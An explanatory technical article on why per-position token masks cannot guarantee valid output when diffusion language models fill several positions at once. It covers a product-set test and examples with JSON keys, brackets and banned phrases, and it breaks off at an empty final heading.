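# Why per-position token masks fail when a diffusion language model fills several positions at once

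## How a diffusion language model fills several positions, and what a per-position mask does

A language model produces text as a row of tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks in its vocabulary. Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token per run of the network. A diffusion language model works on many positions at once. One kind, the masked diffusion language model, starts from a row of blank positions and fills them over several steps, in any order. The attraction is speed, since one run of the network can yield several tokens.

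Language model output often has to follow a hard rule. A call to a software tool has to match the format the tool declares, extracted data has to parse as JSON (a text format for named fields and their values), and an operator may want to ban certain phrases. The usual way to enforce such a rule is a per-position mask, which lists the tokens allowed at one position and gives every other token probability zero. This works well on autoregressive models, but a model that fills several positions in one step can produce a forbidden output even when every mask is correct.

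The literature also uses "mask" for the placeholder in a position that has no token yet, and "remasking" for putting the placeholder back. Calling the placeholder a "blank" avoids confusion by keeping "mask" for the list of permitted tokens.

### One denoising step

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained it by blanking out each token of a text independently, with a probability that varied at random from text to text, and having the network predict the missing tokens. The training loss adds up one term per blank position, each measuring how much probability the network gave to the right token there. No term scores a combination of tokens, so the network's output expresses only which tokens fit the visible text at each blank.

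To generate a response, the decoder (the program that runs the network and picks tokens from its output) places a row of blanks after the prompt. It then repeats a denoising step. The network reads the prompt and the row in its present state, and returns a separate token distribution for every blank position. Write $x$ for the row as it stands, blanks included, and $y$ for a full proposal with a token in all $L$ positions. In the form that Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give it, up to notation, the probability of a proposal is

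$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i(y_i \mid x).$$

This is called the factorised, or mean-field, prediction. Every factor depends on $x$, so the distribution at position 7 reflects all the tokens already in place on both sides. But no factor depends on another entry of $y$, so the token drawn at position 8 has no effect on the draw at position 7.

The decoder draws a token from each distribution to form a full proposal. It commits some of these tokens, so later steps treat them as given, and blanks the rest again. The tokens it commits in the same step form a batch. The network then runs again on the fuller row.

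Nie and colleagues space the steps evenly by default, so a response of $L$ tokens generated in $N$ steps has an average batch size of $L/N$ tokens. A 256-token response in 64 steps has batches of about four tokens.

In theory the decoder should choose at random which tokens to keep, but in practice it keeps the ones the network is most sure of. LLaDA-8B keeps the tokens with the highest probability, while Dream-7B, another open model from 2025, picks the positions whose distributions have the lowest entropy (the least spread). A common alternative, described in *Beyond Replacement* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), sets a probability threshold $\tau$ instead of a fixed number of tokens. The decoder commits every position whose predicted token has a probability of at least $\tau$. If there are none, it commits the single most confident one so that generation does not stall. With $\tau = 0$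 it commits everything in one pass. At $\tau = 0.5$, the two model variants compared in the paper averaged 6.14 and 7.05 tokens per run of the network over twelve benchmarks. The decoder therefore normally commits several tokens at once, which is what makes it fast.

### Blocks, and the models in use

Diffusion language models rarely denoise a long output as a single piece. Nie and colleagues also divide the response into blocks and generate them from left to right, finishing the denoising steps in one block before starting the next. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), a follow-up to their work, gives the number of blocks as $L/B$ for $L$ tokens in blocks of $B$. This makes enforcing a constraint slightly easier, because everything to the left of the current block is already fixed and a batch never spans two blocks. Positions within the block are still as independent as before.

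Much of the experimental work on constraints used LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. By autumn 2026 the field was using larger models, and Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, tested two recent families, LLaDA2.2 with blocks of 32 tokens and DiffusionGemma with blocks of 256. Both produced about eight tokens per run on function-calling tasks with the paper's own constrained decoder. Each family departs from the plain scheme in a way that matters later.

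In standard masked decoding, a committed token stays, but LLaDA2.2 can edit text it has already written. The model card for the 100-billion-parameter version, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, describes two control tokens, DELETE for removing tokens and INSERT for opening new slots. The LLaDA2.2 series uses the editing method of Wang and colleagues, which triggers an edit when the network predicts a different token at a filled position with confidence above a second threshold. This rule does not depend on the constraint, so an edit may break a valid output as easily as it repairs an invalid one.

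DiffusionGemma, which Google announced on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026), starts from random tokens instead of blanks, so it is not strictly a masked diffusion model. At each step, the positions it does not accept get fresh random tokens. According to the DiffusionGemma Team's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), an accepted token can still change until its block is finished, after which the block is frozen. The prediction still factorises across positions, and the team acknowledge that simultaneous choices at different positions can lead to local inconsistencies. When the sampler stops, it outputs the most probable token at each of the 256 positions according to the last prediction. The predictions have usually settled by then, because the normal stopping rule requires very low average entropy and the same top tokens in two consecutive steps, but formally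 the whole block is one batch.

### Why masks work from left to right

Libraries such as XGrammar, Guidance and SGLang enforce constraints on autoregressive models with masks, and the method rests on a short argument. Suppose that the text so far can still be extended to a valid output. For each token in the vocabulary, the decoder checks whether the text plus that token can still be extended. The mask keeps the tokens that pass. At least one does, because the text had a valid extension to begin with. The decoder draws one token from those the mask allows and appends it, and the longer text can again be extended to a valid output. So the decoder computes a new mask and goes on. A marker that ends the output counts as a token like any other, and the mask admits it only when the text is complete. Every output that reaches its end is therefore valid. (An output that runs into a length limit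 may still break off halfway, which is a separate problem.)

The argument holds only if the mask is computed for the exact text that the new token will join. Left-to-right generation always meets this condition because it computes a new mask from the known prefix before drawing each token.

Per-position masks still work when a diffusion model fills positions out of order, as long as it commits one token at a time and recomputes the masks after each. *DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) extends validity to a row with gaps, counting the row as valid if some way of filling its blanks makes it the beginning of a valid output. A decoder can use that definition to compute a mask for any blank, in any order, and the argument above still applies.

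What breaks it is the batch. When the decoder commits tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ in the same step, it has computed both masks for the same row $x$, before drawing either token. If the mask at $i$ allows token $a$, then some valid output has $a$ at position $i$. If the mask at $j$ allows token $b$, then some valid output has $b$ at position $j$. These can be two different outputs, and there may be no valid output that has both. In symbols, with $y$, $y'$ and $z$ ranging over the valid outputs that agree with $x$,

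$$\exists y\,(y_i = a)\ \text{ and }\ \exists y'\,(y'_j = b) \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \exists z\,(z_i = a \text{ and } z_j = b).$$

Left-to-right decoding never needs this implication, because it computes the mask at $j$ with $a$ already in place.

### Four definitions

Let $C(x)$ be the set of valid outputs that agree with $x$ at every position where $x$ has a token. Under block decoding, the later blocks have no tokens yet, so $C(x)$ includes every valid way to fill them.

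The exact mask at position $i$ is the set of tokens that some member of $C(x)$ has there:

$$A_i(x) = \{\, v : y_i = v \text{ for some } y \in C(x) \,\}.$$

No per-position mask can improve on this mask, because removing an allowed token would make some valid output unreachable, and any token added could only lead to an invalid output. Practical systems often use cruder masks, which have their own failures, but filling positions in batches causes problems even with the best per-position mask.

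A joint constraint is a rule on the whole output in which the tokens allowed at one position depend on the tokens at other positions. For example, "exactly one decimal point" is a joint constraint because a position can hold a decimal point only if no other position does, whereas "no digits anywhere" can be checked one position at a time.

The feasible set of a batch $B$ contains the assignments to the batch that can still be extended to a valid output. With $y_B$ for the part of $y$ that falls in the batch,

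$$F_B(x) = \{\, y_B : y \in C(x) \,\}.$$

A joint conflict is a combination of tokens, each allowed by its exact mask, that no valid output in $C(x)$ contains. Because the decoder draws each position's token independently, it can reach any combination that takes one token from each mask, provided that the network gives those tokens some probability. These combinations always include the feasible set, and any outside it are joint conflicts. For a batch of one position, the two sets are the same, so filling blanks one at a time is safe in any order. Whether larger batches have joint conflicts depends on the constraint, and some constraints never produce any.

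### An output with two decimal points

Dang and Ermon give a small example, slightly adapted here. A two-token output must contain one digit and one decimal point, so "1." and ".1" are both valid. Both positions start blank. The exact mask has to allow the point at position 1 because of ".1" and at position 2 because of "1.". Since the decoder draws both tokens in one step, it can produce "..", which is not a number. Both masks also have to allow digits, so it can produce "11", which has no decimal point.

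Changing the masks can't fix this. Removing the decimal point from the tokens allowed at position 1 would rule out ".1", which is a valid output. Filling the positions in two steps would work, because once the decimal point is at position 1, the new mask at position 2 allows only digits.

A better network would not solve this either. If "1." and ".1" are the only two candidates and are equally likely, the correct probability of a point is one half at each position. Drawing the two tokens independently then produces ".." one time in four.

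Always taking the most probable token instead of sampling does not help in general either, though inclusionAI recommends it as the stable default for LLaDA2.2-flash. Suppose all ten digits are possible and the network correctly predicts that outputs of the form "digit, point" have a total probability of 0.6 and those of the form "point, digit" have 0.4, each spread evenly over the digits. At position 1, the point has probability 0.4 and each digit has 0.06. At position 2, the point has 0.6 and each digit has 0.04. The point is the most probable token at both positions, so a decoder that fills both at once will always write "..". A threshold of 0.5 would hold back position 1 in this case, so the result depends heavily on the rule for choosing which positions to fill together.

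### What is at stake

Cao and colleagues point out that fast parallel decoding makes these models attractive for tool calling, requests to other programs and structured data extraction, all of which, unlike chat, need output that exactly follows a schema (a formal description of the permitted fields and values). inclusionAI present LLaDA2.2-flash as built for agents that use tools over many turns, and NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) lists agentic workflows with native function calling among the supported uses. An engineer who reuses exact masks from an autoregressive system will expect every finished output to be valid, and may have removed the check that came after. But when a model commits several tokens at once, the output can still violate some constraints unless the decoder also considers combinations of tokens, for example by choosing the tokens for all positions together.

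Whether anyone notices the conflict depends on when it occurs. If blanks remain after a bad batch, $C(x)$ is empty, so every exact mask is also empty and the decoder has no token it may place, which makes the failure visible. If the conflict occurs in the last batch, there is no further mask to compute, and the decoder returns the invalid output. If that output is a malformed tool call, the receiving parser will probably reject it. If it contains a banned two-token phrase, each mask allowed its token because that token is acceptable in other contexts, and a parser won't catch the phrase because the text is well-formed.

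## Testing whether per-position masks can protect a constraint

Whether exact masks are safe for a batch depends on the shape of the feasible set. The derivation of the test below is original to this reference, although two published results come close to it.

### The product-set condition

Suppose a batch of $n$ positions has a nonempty feasible set $F$, and each position $i$ has a mask $M_i$, which can be any list of tokens. The decoder picks one token from each list, so the combinations it can produce form the product set $M_1 \times \dots \times M_n$.

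The masks should meet two requirements. First, $M_i$ should allow every token that some member of $F$ has at position $i$. These tokens form the exact mask $A_i$, so $M_i$ must contain $A_i$. Second, the masks should never allow a draw that violates the constraint, so the product of the $M_i$ must lie inside $F$.

$F$ itself always lies inside the product of the $A_i$, so putting the three facts together gives

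$$F \;\subseteq\; A_1 \times \dots \times A_n \;\subseteq\; M_1 \times \dots \times M_n \;\subseteq\; F.$$

The chain starts and ends with $F$, so all the sets in it are equal, which means $F$ is a product set and the masks are the exact masks. Conversely, suppose $F$ is a product set $S_1 \times \dots \times S_n$. Then the tokens that occur at position $i$ in $F$ are the tokens in $S_i$, so the exact masks allow $F$ and nothing else. Masks can therefore meet both demands if and only if the feasible set is a product set.

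The condition can be checked by counting, because $F$ lies inside the product of the exact masks and so equals it when the two have the same size. In the earlier example with one digit and one decimal point, each exact mask holds eleven tokens, which gives 121 combinations. Only 20 are valid. The other 101 are joint conflicts, made up of the 100 digit pairs and the string "..".

It is often easier to look for a swap that leaves $F$. A swap copies the token at one position from one member of $F$ into another. If the result falls outside $F$, then $F$ is not a product set, and the result is a joint conflict. If no swap leaves $F$, then $F$ is a product set, because swaps can build any combination that the exact masks allow. We start from a member of $F$ with the right first token, copy in the second token from a member that has it, and continue to the last position. Every intermediate result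 stays in $F$, so the final combination is in $F$ too.

Passing the test guarantees that the constraint won't be violated, whatever the network predicts. If the test fails, violations are possible, and their frequency depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the conflicting tokens, which may be tiny.

*Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (Webb, Shidani and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published statement of the test. It calls a set of positions "entangled" if some combination of tokens is possible at each position separately but not at all of them together, and "free" otherwise. If "possible" means allowed by the constraint, a free set is one whose feasible set is a product set. But the paper uses it to mean occurring in the data distribution. An operator may ban a phrase that is common in the training text, so two positions can be free according to the data even though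 the ban forbids a combination of tokens that it allows separately.

Masks that pass the test also preserve the relative probabilities the network gives to valid combinations. After masking, the decoder rescales each position's probabilities to sum to one. When $F$ is a product set, this gives the same distribution as joint inference, which chooses all positions together from the valid combinations, weighted by the network's probabilities. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for yes/no variables. When an independent distribution is restricted to the outcomes a constraint allows, the variables stay independent only if the remaining outcomes form a product set.

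### Losing valid outputs instead

When the feasible set $F$ is not a product set, per-position masks cannot both guarantee valid draws and allow every valid output. If an engineer keeps the exact masks, some draws may be forbidden combinations. Shrinking the masks until their product fits inside $F$ makes every draw valid but excludes some valid outputs. In the decimal example, allowing only digits at position 1 and only the point at position 2 excludes half of the 20 valid outputs.

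van Krieken and colleagues studied this loss in neurosymbolic learning, which trains neural networks to make predictions that obey logical rules. In one of their examples, a network looks at a traffic light and gives one probability that the red light is on and another that the green light is on. The rule is that they are never on together, which leaves three of the four combinations. If the network treats the lights as independent, it can only rule out the fourth by being certain that red is off or certain that green is off. It cannot express that one of them is on and it doesn't know which. If the rule says that exactly one light is on, the only way to obey it is to settle on a single outcome.

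Their general theorem is that an independent distribution over yes/no variables never violates a constraint if and only if the values it fixes with certainty guarantee the constraint, whatever values the other variables take. Logicians call such a set of fixed values an implicant. With only two possible tokens, a mask allows "yes", "no" or either, so the theorem describes every set of masks that never allows a violation. The product-set condition extends this to larger vocabularies and also requires that the masks keep every usable token.

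Choosing how to shrink the masks is also a problem, because there can be many sets of shrunken masks that block every violation but would let one through if any token were added. Van Krieken and colleagues cite formulas over $n$ yes/no variables for which the number of such sets grows at least as fast as $3^n/n$, which eventually exceeds $2^n$, the number of combinations of values.

The loss can also be almost total. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tests a task in which a model answers $k$ multiple-choice questions and then repeats the answers in the same order. Each answer must match its repeat, so $x_i = x_{k+i}$ for each of the $k$ pairs. If each field can take $q$ values, $q^k$ outputs are valid.

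Suppose a decoder fills all $2k$ fields at once, using masks that allow no violation. If the mask at $x_i$ allowed two values $a$ and $b$, any value $c$ allowed at $x_{k+i}$ would have to equal both, which is impossible. Every mask therefore allows exactly one value, so the decoder can produce only one of the $q^k$ valid outputs. With four possible answers and ten questions, that is one in 1,048,576. The exact masks are no better here because they allow all $q$ values in every field. If the network gives each value equal probability, the chance that all the pairs match is also one in $q^k$.

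A decoder could try to avoid the loss by keeping several sets of shrunken masks and picking one at random for each output, so that no valid output is permanently excluded. Van Krieken and colleagues analysed the corresponding mixtures of independent distributions and found that covering all the valid options requires, in general, exponentially many components. For the equal pairs, the number is $q^k$, one set of masks per valid output. The decoder would also have to pick among the sets with the right probabilities, and would then be doing joint inference indirectly.

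### Testing a batch

The condition applies to the feasible set of a particular batch, so the same constraint can meet it for one batch and fail it for another. For example, if a four-token output has to be a balanced string of round brackets, the only valid outputs are "(())" and "()()".

Both outputs have "(" at position 1 and ")" at position 4. The feasible set for these two positions has one member, which makes it a product set, and the decoder can fill them together. Positions 2 and 3 are different. Each can hold either bracket, so the exact masks allow four combinations:

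| Position 2 | Position 3 | Output | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ) | (()) | yes |
| ) | ( |() | yes |
| ( | ( | ((() | no |
| ) | ) |)) | no |

Suppose instead that the decoder commits position 2 first and then recomputes the mask at position 3. If position 2 is "(", the only valid output left is "(())", so the new mask allows only ")". If position 2 is ")", the only valid output left is "()()", so the new mask allows only "(".

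The decoder can fill the four positions in two steps instead of four, first positions 1, 2 and 4 together and then position 3. A safe batch stays safe if a position with only one possible token is added, because that position adds the same token to every combination. The equal pairs also need only two steps. Any choice of the first $k$ answers has a valid continuation, so those positions form a safe batch, and once they are filled, each of the other $k$ has only one possible token. Every valid output is still possible, whereas shrinking the masks to fill all the fields in one step left only one.

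A decoder that uses a confidence threshold picks its batch only after the network has run, so an engineer who wants a guarantee in advance has to cover every batch it might pick. Testing all the blank positions in a block as one batch can do this, because a product set remains a product set when a position is dropped or its token is fixed. If that batch passes, every smaller batch passes too, and the positions still blank after a step remain safe. For DiffusionGemma, the batch to test is the full block of 256 positions.

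Under a joint constraint, the set of all blanks in the output fails the test at some point. This does not matter if the constraint only links a position in one block to a position in a later block, because the decoder never fills both in the same step.

The result also depends on what the row already contains. Webb and colleagues built a synthetic task called ScanAndAdd, in which each sequence holds nine digits, a three-digit answer and ten commands. Eight commands move a pointer one digit to the right, and the other two add the digit under the pointer to a total, which must match the answer. While the answer and commands are blank, any combination of nine digits is possible, so the decoder can safely fill all nine together. If the answer is already filled in as 18, any one digit can still be 0 but all nine cannot, so the decoder can no longer safely fill them together.

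The network's confidence cannot replace the test. Webb and colleagues prove that whenever a batch has two uncertain positions, the same per-position probabilities fit both a distribution in which the batch is independent and one in which it is entangled. Their construction starts with two independent positions, where the first may hold $a$ or $b$ and the second $c$ or $d$. It moves equal amounts of probability from the combinations $(a,d)$ and $(b,c)$ to $(a,c)$ and $(b,d)$ until either $(a,d)$ or $(b,c)$ becomes impossible. The probability of each token at each position stays the same.

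The masks alone are just as uninformative. If two positions both allow 0 and 1, the constraint may require them to be equal, require them to differ, or not link them at all. Which case holds has to be read from the constraint itself, and this is a problem for samplers that look for independent positions in the network's output.

A batch of one position always passes if the masks are in place, but it requires one run of the network for every token. Webb and colleagues also ran their trained model on ScanAndAdd without any masks, filling every uncertain position in its own step. The model's outputs were correct 98.9% of the time when it wrote the answer last, but only 20.9% of the time when it wrote the answer before the commands. Filling one position at a time removes the error that comes from drawing tokens independently, but the network can still choose a token that leaves no valid completion,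 which an exact mask would have blocked.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Checking a large batch one pair of positions at a time can't show that the batch is safe, because a batch can pass every pairwise check and still fail. Pairwise checks are still useful for finding unsafe batches, since any batch that contains an unsafe pair is unsafe and there are far fewer pairs than combinations to check.

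The smallest example is a parity rule in which three positions each hold a 0 or a 1 and their sum must be even. The valid outputs are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two positions are a safe batch, because the third can make the sum even whatever values they take. Filling all three at once is unsafe, because the masks allow eight combinations and only four are valid. If the two values are equally likely at every position, half of all draws break the rule. With $n$ bits, every group of $n-1$ positions is safe and only the full batch fails, so checking smaller groups is not enough in general.

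Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, using blocks of eight bits in which one bit recorded the parity of the other seven. They generated the data from a known distribution and drew each bit from its exact probability, so network error played no part. They could also adjust how often the parity bit was wrong in the data. When that rate was close to zero, about 50% of the blocks drawn in parallel broke the parity rule. As a control, they drew each block as a whole from the true probabilities of all 256 combinations, which removed this error.

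Parity may look contrived, but counting rules behave in the same way. Exactly two of the ten commands in ScanAndAdd are "add". Any two positions can both be "add", so every pair passes, but three positions cannot all be "add". Each position is "add" with probability 0.2, and if the decoder draws all ten independently, the probability of getting exactly two is

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.302.$$

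Webb and colleagues therefore predicted a wrong count in 69.8% of outputs. Their trained model produced wrong counts in 70.3% and 70.7% of outputs under two orders of filling the fields. Exact masks would not have helped in the order where the answer came last, because they allow both commands at all ten positions.

Looking at the commands in pairs would have shown little of the dependence among all ten. Webb and colleagues calculated the total correlation, which measures how far a group of positions is from being independent, with zero meaning full independence. It was 0.0099 bits for a pair of commands and 1.727 bits for all ten.

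### The cost of exact masks

So far we have assumed that the exact masks are known. Computing them can be hard, because a valid completion may have to fill blanks on both sides of the position.

The difficulty depends on the constraint and how it is written. Dang and Ermon note that inference over general constraints is intractable, and they restrict themselves to constraints that a finite automaton can express. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads tokens from left to right and accepts or rejects the string. For a given automaton, the computation their method needs grows linearly with the length of the output. The method also gives each token's probability under the constraint. If the network gives every token a nonzero probability, the exact mask is the set of tokens whose probability under the constraint is above zero.

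For some simple rules, though, the automaton is very large. Su and Zhang prove that any automaton for the repeated answers needs at least $4^k$ states when each answer has four options. Their proof uses a swap like the one described above. Joining the first half of one valid output to the second half of a different one never gives a valid output, so the automaton's state must record the whole first half. The exact masks for this rule are still easy to compute directly. If one field of a pair has a value, the other has to match it, and if both are blank, either can hold any option.

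Other constraints still require a lot of computation, even in a more suitable form. Su and Zhang's decoder stores each rule as a table over the positions it involves and combines the tables to find a valid output. In one of their benchmarks, the model must complete a chessboard with queens that do not attack each other. The decoder did not attempt 110 of the 1,483 boards because the combined tables would have had between $10^8$ and $10^9$ entries. Computing an exact mask is a less demanding task than making a full joint choice, but the same method would need tables of the same size.

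If exact masks take too much computation, a system has to approximate them. Masks that are too strict exclude some valid outputs. If they are too loose, they may allow a token that has no valid completion, so filling even one position per step is unsafe unless the system checks for a completion before it commits the token.

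## Applying the test to brackets, JSON fields, banned phrases and linked values

The constraints that operators impose fall into a few classes, and the product-set test usually gives the same result for every constraint in a class. When a constraint fails the test, the smallest batch that can produce a joint conflict is also useful to know, because any smaller batch is safe for that step.

### Rules that give each position its own list

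A ban on a single token removes it from the list of allowed tokens at every position. Fixed template text, such as the opening of a JSON object, leaves one allowed token at each of its positions, and so does a cell that the user has already filled in. A slot at a known position that must hold a digit or one of several labels has its own list. None of these rules links one position to another, so the valid outputs form a product set, and masks keep the output valid however many positions the model fills at once. Engineers can also combine these rules freely, because the outputs that satisfy any two of them form another product set, in which each position allows only the tokens on both lists.

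In a 4×4 Sudoku, each of the digits 1 to 4 must appear once in every row, column and 2×2 box. Dang and Ermon used a 21-state automaton to enforce the grid layout and the given digits, which masks could also have enforced. They left out the rule against repeated digits because it would have needed an exponentially larger automaton, so theirs still allows two equal digits in the same row. Su and Zhang used the same partial rule as a control on 900 puzzles, of which Dream-7B solved 26.9% and LLaDA-8B solved 33.7%. Dang and Ermon report 92.4% and 79.6%, so the success rate depends heavily on the rest of the setup.

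A label list is safe only if each label is a single token. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) uses the example of a field that may hold "medical_billing", "medical_coding" or "medical_records". A left-to-right decoder writes the shared beginning, picks the first fragment of one of the three endings, and then has only one way to finish. Suppose the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, divides two of the endings into "cod" + "ing" and "rec" + "ords". If a diffusion model fills both positions in one step, it can write "medical_codords".

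The position must also be known. If an earlier free-text field can be one or two tokens long, everything after it can shift by one position, so whether a given position holds a label or a comma can depend on its neighbours. Edits cause the same problem in LLaDA2.2 because its INSERT and DELETE tokens shift the text that follows them.

### Neighbouring tokens and brackets

Rules about which tokens may be adjacent fail the test when two neighbouring positions are blank. In *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) imagine training data with only two sentences, "He likes apple" and "I play tennis", in equal numbers. A network that has learned this data perfectly gives each of two words a probability of one half at every position. If a decoder fills all three positions at once, eight combinations are equally likely, and six of them mix the two sentences,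 as in "I likes tennis". Per-position masks do not prevent this, because each word is valid at its position.

Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They asked it whether brain cells can move and inspected its predictions for 128 blanks. The model assigned "brain" a noticeable probability at two nearby positions, so sampling both at once could produce "brain brain". They did not count how often this happens.

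A rule that no token may follow itself would forbid that output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, two neighbouring blanks have $V^2$ combinations, and $V$ of them are joint conflicts. Two blanks with a third between them are safe under this rule, because the middle one can take a token that differs from both. A finite automaton can express the rule by storing the last token in its state.

The balanced string of four round brackets failed the test at its two middle positions, but brackets can also link positions that are much further apart. If the output can use both round and square brackets, an opening bracket and its partner form an unsafe pair at any distance, because masks that allow both kinds at both ends also allow "(" to pair with "]".

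A context-free grammar can describe nesting of any depth, and a finite automaton cannot. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, use such grammars for C++ and JSON for this reason. If the depth has a limit, an automaton will do, but it has to remember every bracket that is still open. Cao and colleagues show that for $g$ kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of $d$, the smallest complete deterministic automaton has

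$$1 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{d} g^{\ell}$$

states. For two kinds of bracket and a depth of four, that is 32.

### A token with two closing braces

Mündler and colleagues point out that the pieces of a grammar do not always line up with a model's tokens. As a result, whether a bracket token is valid can depend on a field name elsewhere in the output. Cao and colleagues give the example of the token "}}" in a JSON object that must contain two fields, a and b, each with an object as its value. The token closes the inner object and then its parent, so it is valid if the parent already has both fields and invalid if b is still missing.

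A left-to-right decoder knows which fields the parent has by the time it reaches the closing braces, but a diffusion model may not. Suppose the schema also permits an optional field c. Field a is complete, and the second field is missing only its key and the closing token of its value, with room for a third field afterwards. The key can be "b" or "c", and the closing token can be "}}" or "},", which closes only the inner object and starts another field.

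| Key of the second field | Closing token | What happens next | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | }} | The parent closes with a and b | yes |
| b | }, | Field c follows | yes |
| c | }, | Field b follows | yes |
| c | }} | The parent closes without b | no |

The exact masks allow both keys and both closing tokens, so a decoder that fills the two positions together can produce the last row. The two positions can be far apart because the value between them may be long.

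### Repeated and missing keys

Two key slots are enough to break a simpler JSON object. Suppose it must contain "name" and "age", in either order, and both keys are blank:

`{"____": ..., "____": ...}`

Suppose a JSON object must contain the keys "name" and "age", in either order. Each slot can hold either key, because the other key can still go in the other slot. The decoder can therefore write "name" twice or "age" twice, and only two of the four combinations are valid. If the network gives both orders equal probability, half of all draws repeat one key and omit the other. The receiving program may not report an error. Python's standard JSON parser, for example, accepts a repeated key and keeps the last value.

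A key also constrains its value. If "name" takes text and "age" takes a number, the value's type is known only once the key is in place. Filling a key and its value together can produce `"age": "Ana"`, even if each mask is exact.

A rule against repeated keys can fail when the decoder fills any two blank slots that allow the same key at once. A rule that a required key must appear somewhere is less fragile. Suppose an object has five blank key slots and only "id" is required. Leaving repeats aside, the decoder can fill any four slots with other keys because the fifth can still hold "id", so only a batch of all five can fail. With $s$ blank slots and $m$ required keys still missing, the smallest failing batch has $s-m+1$ slots, or two slots if that number is larger.

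A common workaround is to fix the order of the keys in advance. If every field is required, the keys become template text, which masks can protect. (An optional field still causes trouble, because leaving it out shifts everything after it.) But a fixed order excludes valid outputs, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues measured this on 2,495 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls, using their own decoder, which kept every output valid in both conditions. LLaDA2.2 got 72.71% of the cases right with a fixed order and 81.60% with any order allowed. DiffusionGemma's accuracy rose from 37.27% to 81.56%. Without constraints, the corresponding change to the prompt moved accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the fixed order ruled out answers the models were more likely to produce.

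If keys can appear in any order, a decoder has to track which ones have already appeared, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of keys. Cao and colleagues' decoder stores the set of keys seen so far as a value that it updates while reading the output. It checks that a key is new before accepting it, and that no required key is missing before closing the object.

### Equal values, references and counts

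Two fields that must be equal form an unsafe pair, as the repeated answers in the previous section showed. A reference is less strict because it only has to match one of several declared values. Suppose a record declares two users and then an action by one of them, and all three names are blank. The decoder can fill the action's user and one declared user with different names, because the other declared user can still match. The record can become invalid only if the decoder fills all three names at once. If it fills in the declared users first, a mask can then limit the action's user to those two names.

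Su and Zhang tested decoders that enforce everything except such links. In one test, models built workflows of function calls by choosing each call from a list of candidates that included the correct one. Every call had the right types, but only 1.6% and 0.8% of the workflows ran successfully. Enforcing the relations between calls raised this to 16.1%. Five in six workflows still failed, so consistent links were far from the only difficulty.

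In another test, models wrote JSON records with two or three users and an action that referred to them. The decoder chose all tokens jointly, using an automaton for the schema. Choosing tokens jointly enforces only the rules encoded in the constraint, so although every record was well formed, 27–51% had the wrong number of users, depending on the model, and 64–73% had a broken reference.

Counting rules tend to need larger batches before they fail. If exactly $m$ of $n$ blank positions must hold a certain token, the smallest failing batch has

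$$\min(m,\, n-m) + 1$$

positions. A batch of that size can either contain one copy too many or leave too few positions for the copies that are missing. For the two "add" commands among ten in ScanAndAdd, the formula gives three. A finite automaton handles such a rule easily, since it only has to keep a running count.

### Banned phrases

Suppose an investment firm bans the phrase "guaranteed returns" but allows either word on its own, and each word is one token. If two neighbouring positions are blank and no other restriction applies, $V^2-1$ of the $V^2$ possible pairs are valid. The exact masks allow every token at each position, so they also allow the banned pair.

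Masks that never produce the phrase must drop "guaranteed" from the first list or "returns" from the second. Dropping "guaranteed" removes all $V$ pairs that begin with it, but only one of those is banned. The other $V-1$ are valid, such as "guaranteed delivery". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that removes 99,999 valid pairs. Dropping "returns" removes just as many.

The loss that matters is the probability of the excluded text, which is high wherever the word "guaranteed" belongs, even though only about one in 100,000 possible pairs is lost. Operators also tend to ban phrases that a model often writes, so both tokens may have a high probability at neighbouring positions. A decoder that commits its most confident predictions is then likely to fill both in the same step.

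**Unknown position.** The phrase can start at any of the first $n-1$ positions in a block of $n$ blanks. Removing a token from one position's list blocks only one of these starting points, so safe masks need at least $n-1$ removals, or 31 for a block of 32 tokens. An engineer could ban "guaranteed" at the first 31 positions, ban "returns" at the last 31, or choose which word to ban for each starting point. Every option forces the model to avoid words that are harmless in most contexts.

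**Tokens already in place.** If "guaranteed" is already in the row, the exact mask at the next position drops "returns" without losing any valid output. Likewise, if "returns" is already there, the mask at the previous position drops "guaranteed". Masks can therefore also block a banned phrase that crosses a block border, provided the earlier block can no longer change.

**Longer phrases.** The banned phrase "no hidden fees" has three positions, again with one token per word. If all three are blank, the decoder can safely fill any two at once because the third can still take a different word, so the smallest failing batch has three positions. But if "hidden" is already in place, filling the positions on either side of it together is unsafe, so a decoder that avoids filling neighbouring positions together can still write the phrase. In general, the smallest failing batch consists of all the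 phrase's blank positions, as long as there are at least two.

For a banned phrase of $k$ tokens at a known position, safe masks still have to exclude one of the phrase's tokens from its position. If all $k$ positions are blank, this also rules out $V^{k-1}-1$ valid combinations. The engineer can at least choose to exclude the token with the fewest legitimate uses.

Left-to-right decoders usually ban a phrase by blocking its last token whenever the text so far ends with the rest of the phrase. This check can fail unnoticed in a diffusion decoder. If the phrase's earlier tokens are still blank, the check finds no match and allows the last token.

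### The same text in different tokens

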